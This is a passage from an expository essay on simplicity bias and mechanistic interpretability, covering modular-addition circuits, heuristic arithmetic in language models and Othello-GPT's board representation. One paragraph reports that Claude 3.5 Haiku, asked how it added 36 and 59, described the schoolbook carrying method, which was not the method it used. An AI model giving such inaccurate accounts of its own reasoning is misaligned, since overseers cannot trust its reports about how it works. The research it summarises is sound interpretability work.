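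The same thing happened with pictures of a handwritten digit above a photograph, always a zero with a car or a one with a truck. The networks classified them by the digit alone. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) repeated a similar test and found that networks still relied on the digits after longer training.

These networks follow a single rule that is about as compact as a rule can be, so they are evidence against equating compactness with explanation, but not evidence that training produces a patchwork of fragments. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends distrusting simple solutions to problems that engineers have failed to solve for decades, and uses a small network to detect when a dataset can be solved by a shortcut. The best strength for a simplicity preference also depends on the task. *A Modern Look at Simplicity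 Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) varied the preference in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and found that recognising unfamiliar kinds of image and withstanding deliberately altered ones required different strengths.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain both the successes and the failures with the two-part code. An ideal compressor that has N examples picks the model that minimises

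L(model) + N × (extra bits per example),

where the extra bits measure how far the model's predictions fall short of the best possible ones. Suppose a crude cue takes 100 bits to describe and wastes half a bit per example. The true rule takes 1,000 bits and wastes 0.05, because the labels contain some errors that it cannot predict. A model that also memorises the quirks of each data source takes 20,000 bits and wastes nothing. The crude cue gives the shortest total up to 2,000 examples, the true rule from there to 380,000, and the memorising model after that.

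A test of this theory used pictures of digits that also carried a colour and a watermark. The networks had to tell whether a digit was below or above five. Colour was an easy but unreliable cue, and using the watermarks meant memorising a set of arbitrary patterns. With more data, the networks changed which cue they relied on, as the theory predicted.

The same arithmetic is a reason to doubt that compression leads to a few rules. Suppose a partial rule takes 200 bits to describe and saves one bit on one token in a million. After 200 million tokens it has saved as many bits as its description takes, and developers train large language models on trillions. Even a perfect compressor would therefore keep a great many narrow rules, except where a broader rule made them unnecessary.

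### Why partial rules can survive training

Freeborn gives three reasons to expect patchworks. First, a model flexible enough to memorise random labels can also fit real data piecemeal in many ways. Second, patchworks are easier to discover, because gradient descent improves a network locally and may find rules that work for many cases before it finds one that works for all. Third, once a patchwork has made the loss low, further training puts little pressure on the network to reorganise it.

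Parity shows that a rule can take one sentence to state and still be hard for training to discover. The task is to say whether a string of random zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Someone who has read all but one of the digits still has only a 50% chance of being right, so gradient descent has no partial version of the rule to improve step by step.

The argument from stability is weaker for models that rarely train on the same example twice. Large language models train on much of their text only once, so a patchwork that fails on new text keeps producing errors for training to reduce. Training may still reduce those errors by adding more patches instead of forming a general rule.

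From these reasons Freeborn derives what he calls the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis. It holds that deep learning systems often do understand something about their subject, but that their understanding tends to have five defects:

- Symbolic misalignment: the quantities inside the network do not match the natural variables of the subject.
- Non-reducibility: the network relies on many locally effective mappings instead of a few general principles.
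- Local fracturing: a small change to the input can alter the network's behaviour sharply although nothing relevant has changed in the world.
- Proxy-dependent fragmentation: the network depends on regularities that hold only in the training data.
- Representational fragmentation: the underlying factors are spread over many units and mixed together, so nobody can cleanly separate or reuse them.

Evidence for one of these defects is not necessarily evidence for the others. The networks that classified cars and trucks by the digits above them relied on a proxy, but they used one simple rule. Only non-reducibility directly means that a network has many rules where a few would suffice.

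Freeborn expects unification rather than fragmentation when training consistently favours compression and the subject contains a simple regularity that training can discover and the architecture can represent. Modular addition with weight decay meets both conditions. Designers can also make patchworks less likely by building a symmetry or a conservation law into the architecture. Freeborn bases his hypothesis on a few cases and does not estimate how often the conditions hold in large models.

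### Short solutions that training misses

If training lacks pressure towards compression, an obvious remedy is to make description length part of the objective. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, prove that asymptotically optimal objectives of this kind exist for transformers. As the transformer gains layers and working space, the shortest description under such an objective comes within a constant of the best that any two-part code could achieve, whatever the dataset.

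Shaw and colleagues' proof constructs a transformer whose weights act as an interpreter for a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer. Adjustable entries placed in front of the input hold the program. Describing a function with a program of z bits then takes z bits plus a fixed number for the interpreter. They also prove that one such objective is differentiable, so gradient descent can be applied to it. Like the variational code for image labels, this objective uses fewer bits for weights that need less precision. It also uses fewer bits when weights cluster around a few shared values.

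The theorem implies that a short description exists for any regularity with a short program, but not that training will find it. To test separately whether training finds it, the researchers wrote a program for parity, compiled it into transformer weights, and compared the result with transformers that started from random weights.

| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the weights | Training accuracy | Accuracy beyond the training distribution |
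|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary loss | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2.8 million | 100% | 60.4% |
| Compiled program | Description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The compiled solution scores far better on the objective, at less than a three-thousandth of the length, but gradient descent from random weights never found a solution close to it. The randomly initialized networks fitted their training set perfectly but did little better than guessing on strings of other lengths.

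Shaw and colleagues saw the same failure in a two-layer network that only had to copy its input, so it cannot be explained entirely by parity being unusually hard for gradient descent. The code should have let the weights gather in several tight clusters, which take few bits to send. During training the clusters merged into one broad cluster, and the researchers suspect that this contributed to the failure. A better optimiser might avoid it, so the experiment shows a failure of present methods rather than a limit on what networks can learn.

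### One function, many implementations

None of these measures of simplicity directly counts the rules inside a network. For example, a network could detect whether a binary number from 0 to 127 is even by using one unit that reads the last digit. Another could use 64 units that each recognise a different even number. Both networks give the same 128 answers, so they have the same complexity by Mingard and colleagues' measure, which depends only on the list of outputs. They also score the same on Shah and colleagues' measure, which depends only on the boundary between the classes.

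The arguments about weights do favour the single unit. If that unit does all the detecting, the other 63 can stay switched off, so many of their weights can change without raising the loss, which makes the low-loss region larger. Weight decay also favours the single unit, since 64 working detectors need more and larger weights than one.

But a network that already uses 64 detectors gives correct answers, so the ordinary loss does almost nothing to change it. Freeborn cites an argument by Kumar and colleagues (2025) that training often leaves abilities split into disconnected, redundant fragments even when the outputs are excellent. Weight decay can push a network out of such a state if the weights can shrink gradually while the answers stay correct, as they evidently can in modular addition. In the parity experiment, even an explicit penalty on description length did not lead gradient descent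 to the 870-bit solution.

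## Trained networks that contain a single compact algorithm

Gradient descent did not find the short program for parity, but it did find a short method for addition modulo 113. Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer that had learned this task computes its answers. Later researchers have trained hundreds of similar networks to see whether they all use the same method.

The transformer receives two numbers from 0 to 112, followed by an equals sign, and scores each of the 113 possible answers. Its answer is the one with the highest score. It soon learned to answer correctly for the 30% of pairs in its training data, but kept failing on the withheld pairs for thousands of epochs (passes through the training data). After about 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on the withheld pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump in accuracy grokking.

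### Addition as rotation

On a clock face with 113 hours, 110 is at 350.4 degrees and 5 is at 15.9 degrees. Their angles add up to 366.4 degrees, which is 6.4 degrees past a full turn, where 2 is. Adding angles this way drops full turns, just as adding modulo 113 drops multiples of 113.

The network uses several clocks of this kind. On a clock with frequency k, moving from one number to the next covers k/113 of a turn, or w = 2πk/113 in radians. The network's embedding, the first step of its computation, converts the number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), which give its position on the clock. The middle layers then combine the two positions by the angle-addition identities:

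cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

The last layer applies the same kind of identity once more, to turn the clock back by the candidate answer c:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).

The score for c is the sum of these cosines over all the clocks. For 110 + 5 and c = 2, a + b − c is 113, so each clock makes exactly k whole turns and its cosine is 1, the maximum. No other answer from 0 to 112 returns any clock to its starting point, because 113 is prime.

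With a single frequency, the correct answer would score only slightly higher than some wrong ones. With k = 41 alone, the wrong answers 13 and 104 score 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer. Each is eleven steps from the correct answer, and eleven steps of 41 come to 451, one short of four full turns of 113. The trained network uses five frequencies, and a wrong answer that scores well on one of them usually scores badly on another.

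| Frequency k | Score for 2 | Score for 3 | Score for 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.712 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.367 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.651 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.692 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.969 | −0.651 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 2.59 |

The highest-scoring wrong answers are 18 and 99, which are tied. The table gives all five frequencies equal weight, while the trained network gives some of them about one and a half times the weight of others. The right answer still gets the maximum from each frequency.

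This is close to what Kitcher meant by an argument pattern. One formula with blanks for a, b, c and w yields all 12,769 entries. Each of the five clocks covers the whole table and follows the same formula, so they differ from a collection of partial rules, even though the network also adds their outputs together.

### Removing and replacing the parts

Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network depends on the waves in its weights, which could be a by-product of something else. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss sharply, while removing any of the other 51 did no harm. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%. Deleting only the ten directions that carry the five sines and cosines in the activations just before the output raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by giving every answer the same probability.

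Most of the network's 512 hidden neurons closely follow a formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Substituting that formula for 433 of them raised the loss by only 3%, and keeping only the terms that depend on a + b reduced the loss by 77%. If the rotation algorithm were just a rough summary of something more complicated, dropping the other terms should have made the network worse. The improvement suggests that those terms were mostly noise.

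Freeborn repeated the experiment with a two-layer transformer trained on 60% of the pairs, and it also grokked. He treated the network's scores for each answer as a 113 × 113 table and measured how strongly each pair of frequencies contributed to it. A table with no pattern would spread across all the frequency pairs, but a small subset dominated these tables. Some of this concentration would appear in any network that scores answers purely by the sum of the inputs, since its tables can use at most 113 of the 12,769 possible frequency pairs. Freeborn did not trace the circuit, so his replication confirms that the network came to depend on the sum but does not show how the network computes it.

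### The algorithm forms before the jump

Nanda and colleagues used the five frequencies to track how the algorithm developed during training. They measured the network's loss with only those frequencies kept in its output (the restricted loss) and its loss on the training pairs with those frequencies removed (the excluded loss).

For the first 1,400 epochs the excluded loss fell along with the training loss, so the network was memorising its pairs without the five frequencies. From then until about epoch 9,400 the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, which means the network was coming to rely on the rotation algorithm. Its loss on the withheld pairs hardly moved during this time and dropped only in the last phase, when weight decay removed the memorised answers. *A Toy Model of Universality*, discussed below, attributes this delay to noise from the memorised solution,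 which had been hampering the general one.

For several thousand epochs, the network contained much of a compact algorithm but still predicted unseen cases badly. Anyone judging it by test accuracy would have concluded that it had only memorised the training data.

### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked whether every network that learns modular addition does it this way. They trained transformers to add modulo 59 and varied the strength of attention, the mechanism that sets how much each input contributes. With attention at full strength, the networks appeared to use the algorithm described above, which the researchers named the clock. With attention fixed so that both inputs count equally, they found a different algorithm, which they named the pizza.

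The pizza algorithm averages the positions of the two numbers instead of adding their angles. On an ordinary twelve-hour clock, the pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 2 and 2 all sum to 4, and their midpoints all lie on the line from the centre towards 2. The network therefore only has to find which line, or thin slice, the midpoint lies in. The score for c is

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)),

which is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on the distance between the two numbers. The method fails when they are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ.

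Using several circles makes up for this. One pizza network got 32.8% of the pairs right when the researchers restricted it to a single circle and 91.4% when they let it use three. The pizza formula accounted for over 99% of the variation in each circle's scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. Both algorithms are short and give perfect answers, so the researchers could not have used accuracy to tell which one a network had learned.

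Some networks fit neither description. Zhong and colleagues called a network circular if its embedding consisted almost entirely of pure waves. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers met this standard, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. In some of the others, the numbers lay along a line or a twisted curve. The standard is strict enough to exclude a network that mixed two frequencies in one direction, so the networks that failed may well contain something compact too. Zhong and colleagues left them for later work.

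### One description for all the variants

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the clock and the pizza are the same algorithm. Across hundreds of trained networks, they found that the input to each hidden neuron's non-linear step is usually a wave in a plus a wave in b, with the same frequency. If the two waves are aligned, the neurons that share a frequency jointly encode a disc, as in the pizza. If the alignments are independent, the neurons encode a torus, and the disc is a flattened version of it.

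Transformers with full attention produced the disc, and so did a trained "clock" network that the researchers downloaded from Zhong and colleagues' collection. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. The first analysis still holds in outline, with inputs represented as waves and scores that peak at the right sum, but the step in between is revised. Even for this tiny network, researchers agreed on the formula for the output well before they agreed on how the network computes it.

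*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) makes a more abstract proposal, which starts from the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem breaks a problem about a large modulus into problems about its factors. For example, if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. A prime such as 113 cannot be split this way, but each neuron responds to answers that lie near one another on its frequency's clock, so each frequency narrows down the candidates, and a few frequencies together leave only one.

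The proposal predicts how many frequencies a network needs. If the network picks m of them at random for a modulus n, then the right answer beats every other by at least a fraction δ of its own score, with probability at least ρ, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For n = 113, a margin of 10% and a probability of 90%, the right-hand side is about 5.2, so six frequencies are enough. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied used five. McCracken and colleagues trained networks on moduli of very different sizes and found that the number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of the modulus.

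The proposal is not very stringent in Kitcher's sense. It leaves open how the neurons detect the stretches of each clock, so some of the unity comes from describing the networks loosely. It still has content, because its prediction about frequencies succeeded, with one exception. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learn every available frequency, about n/2 of them, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why adding a layer or an embedding cuts the number to a handful.

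He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied a network of 512 neurons trained to add numbers modulo 23. After training, each neuron used one of the 11 frequencies and gave a noisy answer on its own. The neurons at each frequency have evenly spread offsets, so most of the noise cancels when the network adds their outputs. In an idealised version of the network, some noise remains at double each input. For 110 + 5 modulo 113, the scores would have a full peak at the correct answer, 2, and half-height peaks at 107 and 10, which are 110 + 110 and 5 + 5 modulo 113.

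He et al. call this a majority vote. One formula describes all 512 voters, which differ mainly in frequency and offset. A network can therefore work by majority vote and still have a compact rule.

### Other operations

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda, 2023) extends the rotation algorithm to groups in general. A group is a system whose elements can be combined much as numbers can be added. For example, the shuffles of a deck of cards form a group, and doing one shuffle after another combines them. A rotation is a simple kind of matrix. In the extended algorithm, the network represents each element of the group as a matrix and combines elements by multiplying their matrices.

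According to McCracken and colleagues, Dashiell Stander and colleagues then examined networks trained on shuffles under identical conditions and found a different method. Those networks sorted the shuffles into sets called cosets; one coset, for example, might contain every shuffle that moves the bottom card to the top. A network can identify the answer by finding enough of the cosets that contain it. McCracken and colleagues agree with Stander, and conjecture that networks learn exact or approximate cosets for every group. They have not tested the many groups between modular addition, which has very little structure, and shuffles, which have a great deal. Both sides think the networks learned something compact, but they disagree about what it was.

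*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that networks that grok multiplication modulo a prime do it by turning multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3: for instance, 2 is 3², 6 is 3³ and 5 is 3⁵. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add the exponents 2 and 3 to get 3⁵, which is 5. If the numbers are put in order of their exponents, the network's weights again show a few clean waves. In the ordinary order, the weights appear to use all frequencies at once, which had suggested a more complicated and less readable method.

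*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes an image generator that learned to add numbers shown as pictures. In the simplest setting, with one fixed picture per number, this model also encoded the numbers as waves and combined them using trigonometric identities.

### How a neuron acquires its frequency

At the start of training, each neuron's random weights contain a little of every frequency. He and colleagues prove, for a simplified network with small starting weights, that the frequencies in a neuron grow separately and at different speeds. The frequency that starts out strongest and best aligned between the neuron's input and output weights comes to dominate. The random starting weights therefore determine which frequencies the network ends up using, which is why separate training runs produce different sets.

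Gradient descent doesn't always force this outcome. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) considers a single ReLU neuron trained on the whole addition table without weight decay. From some starting weights, which random initialisation has a real chance of producing, the neuron either switches off permanently or memorises one entry of the table. In the simplest examples, its weights end up spread equally over all the frequencies, so for a modulus of 113 each of the 56 frequencies gets 1/56 of the total. One neuron could never learn the whole table, so this result doesn't conflict with the findings on whole networks, but it means the waves depend on more than the task and the training rule.

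### Structure and scale

Researchers know far more about how accuracy changes with scale than about how internal structure changes. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2026) measured both in small transformers that predict sequences of the letters A, B and C, generated by a process with three hidden states. The best possible predictor tracks the probability of each hidden state and updates it after every letter. Because the three probabilities add to one, two numbers hold everything about the past that is useful for prediction. A probe can read approximate values of these probabilities from the transformer's last layer.

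Farrugia-Roberts trained 16 transformers, each with about 142,000 parameters, for 10 million steps. As training went on, the transformers' predictions and the probe's readings both got closer to the ideal. After an initial period, both errors fell smoothly and roughly as power laws, meaning that each tenfold increase in training divided the error by a similar factor. In one transformer trained for 100 million steps, the probe error eventually began to rise again and then seemed to level off. He suggests that a finite transformer cannot represent the exact probabilities, so it may pass close to the ideal before settling on an approximation.

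In this setting the structure sharpened gradually as the predictions improved. This is only a correlation, and a probe cannot show that the transformer uses the information it decodes. Farrugia-Roberts varied the amount of training but not the size of the network.

The addition experiments give mixed hints about the effect of network size. McCracken and colleagues found that neurons in wider one-layer networks followed a single wave more closely, but Zhong and colleagues found that deeper networks were much less likely to have circular embeddings. All of these networks are far smaller than modern language models, so neither trend is much evidence of what happens at that size.

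### How favourable the case is

Modular addition was a promising place to look for a compact algorithm. Its rule can be written in nine characters, the researchers knew the relevant mathematics, and the networks were small enough to study neuron by neuron. Training also put strong pressure on the networks to be simple. Weight decay, which this task seems to need, shrank every weight in Nanda and colleagues' transformer by a thousandth at each step. The pressure can be weaker when data are plentiful. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained on 90% of the addition table with far smaller penalties and still found the waves.

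These experiments show that ordinary training can produce a compact algorithm that nobody built in. They do not show how often this happens, because researchers chose the tasks for their short rules. Nanda and colleagues note that their analysis took a great deal of manual work even though a single circuit solved the task, and that larger models use many more circuits to solve much harder tasks.

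The algorithm's range is also narrow. Freeborn notes that nothing suggests the network has a general grasp of arithmetic. A person who understands addition modulo 113 can immediately add modulo 114, but the transformer would have to train again because it has no input for the number 113 and its clocks have the wrong number of steps.

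## Trained networks that combine many partial rules

Unlike the networks trained only on modular addition, a language model learns ordinary arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, and its weights must also serve thousands of other purposes. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) analysed four such models and concluded that they calculate with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a memorised table of answers. This is a large set of simple rules, each of which raises the scores of some plausible answers.

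### Subtracting 68 from 226

The four models were GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B. Each problem was four tokens, such as "226 − 68 =", and the model had to produce the answer as the next token.

The researchers used activation patching to find the important components. They ran the model on "226 − 68 =" but replaced one component's activity with its activity on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =". If the probability of 158 fell and that of 38 rose, the component was important.

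This left a small circuit. In the smaller Llama model, the first feed-forward layer (a layer of ordinary neurons, which alternates with attention layers) marks each number with some of its properties. One neuron there responds to numbers above 100, such as 226, and another to numbers that end in 8, such as 68. Three attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, then copy the first number, the minus sign and the second number to the position of the equals sign. From layer 16 onwards, neurons at that position respond to features of the problem and raise the scores of particular answers. One neuron in layer 24, for example, responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range.

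Most of the important neurons fit one of a few types of rule:

- Range: a number in the problem, or its answer, lies within certain limits.
- Remainder: one of these numbers leaves a given remainder, such as 2 when divided by 5.
- Digit pattern: one of them has certain digits in certain places, such as a 1 in the hundreds and a 2 in the units.
- Equal numbers: both numbers in the problem are the same, so a subtraction gives 0.
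- Several answers: the neuron favours a small set of unrelated results. This type occurs only in division.

Four rules of this kind can together determine the answer to 226 − 68, although no single one does. In the simplified table below, each rule adds one point to every candidate answer that satisfies it.

| Rule | 153 | 158 | 168 | 258 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
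| Remainder 3 when divided by 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Even | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Middle digit 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Real neurons follow such rules less neatly. One in the last layers, which the researchers classify as responding to sums between 240 and 270, most strongly promotes the ten numbers from 250 to 259. Another promotes numbers that end in 63 or 64. Both promote the right answer when it is 264, but the first promotes several wrong answers more strongly.

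### How much the rules explain

Nikankin and colleagues measured the circuit's faithfulness, meaning how much of the model's behaviour remains when every component outside the circuit is held at its average activity. Let NL be the score of the correct answer divided by the highest score that any answer receives. The faithfulness of a circuit c is then

F(c) = (NL(c) − NL(∅)) / (NL(M) − NL(∅)),

where M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every component held at its average. The circuit scored 0.96 on average over the four operations. That does not mean it answers 96% of problems correctly, because a circuit that scores the right answer just below a wrong one still comes out close to 1.

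Only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were needed for high faithfulness. That makes 3,200 neurons over sixteen layers for each operation, and the researchers could assign 91% of them to at least one type of rule. But neurons qualify easily. A neuron counts as following a rule if 60% of the problems that activate it most are problems the rule covers, and there are 83 remainder rules alone for each number in the problem and for the answer. The researchers also defined the types after looking at the neurons, and they acknowledge that the model may divide the task up differently.

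Switching off neurons gives stronger evidence. When the researchers switched off every neuron of one type, accuracy on problems covered by that rule fell by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%, and fell less on other problems. The model still solved most of the covered problems because several other rules supported the same answers. For each problem, the researchers then worked out from its numbers which rules should apply and switched off neurons for those rules. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons for rules that did not apply. In Pythia, switching off 25 neurons per layer for the applicable rules reduced accuracy almost to zero.

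The same approach gives some idea of why the model makes mistakes. The researchers compared 50 problems that the smaller Llama model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, so a shortage of rules did not cause the errors. But those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer, either because some failed to respond when they should have or because they gave more support to other numbers.

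Pythia's developers published copies of the model from different stages of training, so the researchers could trace how the rules arose. They began at step 23,000, the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic, and found that the neurons used in the final model took up their roles gradually until training ended at step 143,000. On average across these stages, the neurons that kept their roles to the end supplied 79% of the rules' total contribution to accuracy. The researchers saw no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method, and no sudden reorganisation like the one in modular addition. The model seems to have added to its first rules rather than replacing them with a general one.

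### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, nearly the same models, and found something much more orderly. In all three, the activity for a number a closely follows a shape they call a generalised helix:

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), … for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100].

The first entry grows linearly with the number. The other eight give positions on four clocks, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps, and the matrix C maps all nine values into the model's activity. The 10-step clock gives the last digit, and the 2-step clock separates odd numbers from even.

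To test whether the model uses this shape, the researchers gave GPT-J a problem with the wrong first number and patched in the helix for the right one. This raised the correct answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for patching in the complete activity. A general-purpose summary, also made of nine values but free to take whatever shape fitted best, raised it by only 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect.

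Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the model adds by turning these clocks, much as the small transformers do in modular addition. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for a and b to the last token. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b, and later layers convert that helix into scores for the possible answers. If the four clocks counted equally, an answer that is off by d would score

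cos(2πd/2) + cos(2πd/5) + cos(2πd/10) + cos(2πd/100).

The correct answer scores 4. An answer off by one scores about 1.1, and one off by ten scores 3.8. An answer off by 100 also scores 4, so the clocks give 95 and 195 the same score, and the model needs the straight-line part of the helix or something else to separate them.

This account has gaps. The researchers could not isolate the central step, in which the helices for a and b become the helix for a + b. They replaced the inputs to GPT-J's 4,587 most important neurons with a formula built from linear and periodic functions of a, b and a + b, which preserved about 75% of the performance achieved with the real inputs. The helix also did worse than the general-purpose summary on dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0. The researchers acknowledge that turning clocks could be one of several methods the models use.

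### One skill at two levels

Nikankin and colleagues say that models add without an algorithm, and Kantamneni and Tegmark say that models use one. The same neurons may be consistent with both descriptions. Suppose a neuron's input is a wave in the sum a + b with a period of 5. The neuron is most active when the sum leaves a certain remainder after division by 5, so anyone who studies it alone will classify it as a remainder rule. A neuron that follows a wave with a period of 100 is active over a broad band of sums and looks like a range rule. Researchers who describe thousands of such neurons one at a time will produce a long list, but if the neurons all follow one formula with different periods and offsets, that formula is a single argument pattern in Kitcher's sense.

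*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggests a similar reconciliation for Llama 3 8B, based on digits instead of waves. It describes separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds digits of an answer. Many of the most important neurons in those circuits show the patterns that Nikankin and colleagues found, so the heuristics may be what researchers see when they examine a digit circuit one neuron at a time. The comparison is small and its results are preliminary.

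The reconciliation can't cover everything. Nikankin and colleagues regard the earlier evidence for waves as a partial view, since many neurons respond to other features. They also found that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to that operation, so even if one formula describes addition, the model has no single method for arithmetic. Multiplication looks particularly piecemeal. According to Deng et al., in *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, models learn a hierarchy of shortcuts instead of the multiplication algorithm, starting with those that need the fewest input tokens. The last digit of a product is easy because it depends only on the last digits of the two numbers.

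Researchers at Anthropic traced addition in a larger commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and published the result in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread in March 2025. They worked with features, which are patterns of activity that respond to a recognisable property, and graphed which features drive which others. For 36 + 59, the graph has two pathways. One estimates the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other finds the exact last digit, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leading to a feature for sums ending in 5. The model answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Each pathway gives only part of the answer, but together they determine the sum if the estimate is within about four of it.

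The feature for "6 plus 9" is a very narrow rule, one entry in a memorised table of one-digit sums, but the model uses it in a wide variety of texts, including columns of astronomical measurements, tables of costs, and academic references. In one reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model has to predict the year of publication. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. The model also uses such features for intermediate steps, such as adding 4 + 5 before multiplying by 3.

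Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator* reports similar reuse in Llama 3.1 8B. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It apparently uses its machinery for adding numbers, although a separate rule for each combination of month and interval would give the same answers. A collection of partial rules can therefore contain parts that are used as widely as Kitcher would want, but counting the rules inside a skill does not reveal this wide use.

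When the researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, its answer described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which was not the method it had used. A model can learn that explanation from text and learn to add in a quite different way, so its ability to state a compact rule is not evidence that it follows one.

All of these neuron-level findings come from models released between 2021 and 2024. Increasing model size from 8 to 70 billion parameters did not replace the bag of heuristics with a general algorithm. Removing the matching neurons did more damage in the larger Llama model than in GPT-J or Pythia, which Nikankin and colleagues take as a sign of better-developed heuristics. Later work extends the idea to other tasks. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) examines whether the same neurons serve problems written in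 symbols, words and code. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) covers comparisons such as 2 kilometres against 500 metres, where looking only at the numbers gives the wrong answer. It defines the candidate rules from the task before looking inside any model, which avoids fitting labels to neurons afterwards, and tests them against the correct comparison rule. These studies do not establish how the strongest models of 2026 add. Kantamneni and Tegmark warn that models of different sizes, or with different ways of splitting numbers into tokens, may learn different algorithms. A model that writes out its working can also follow a procedure that it never carries out in a single step.

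### A board inside a network

For arithmetic, it is unclear whether the partial rules share a common structure. In networks trained on the board game Othello, researchers have found both a shared structure and the separate rules that produce it.

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves such as "D3, C5, F6". They gave it no description of the board or the rules. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square that players can fill, and the tokens did not indicate which squares are neighbours.

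After the model was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal in only 0.01% of cases, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves. Its top prediction was illegal in only 0.02% of cases, even though the test included games that began with the fourth.

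A list of moves does not directly show who owns each square, since a black disc placed on E5 three moves ago may have turned white (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*). Li and colleagues therefore trained probes to read each square's state (black, white or empty) from the network's activity. Probes with one hidden layer misclassified only 1.7% of squares at the best layer. The same kind of probe misclassified 26% of squares in a network with random weights, so the probe was not simply computing the board from the moves itself.

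To test whether the network uses this information, the researchers also changed its activity until the probe's output showed a different board, for example with one disc's colour reversed. They then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The change reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game can reach, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have memorised which moves go with those boards, so it must work out legal moves from its internal record of the squares.

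Li and colleagues first tried to read the board with linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the network's activity, but these were wrong about more than 20% of squares. The probes were trained to read whether each disc was black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network instead records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent ("mine" or "yours"). Whether "mine" means black depends on whose turn it is, and a weighted sum cannot reverse its answer every turn. Linear probes that they trained to read "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right about up to 99.6% of squares.

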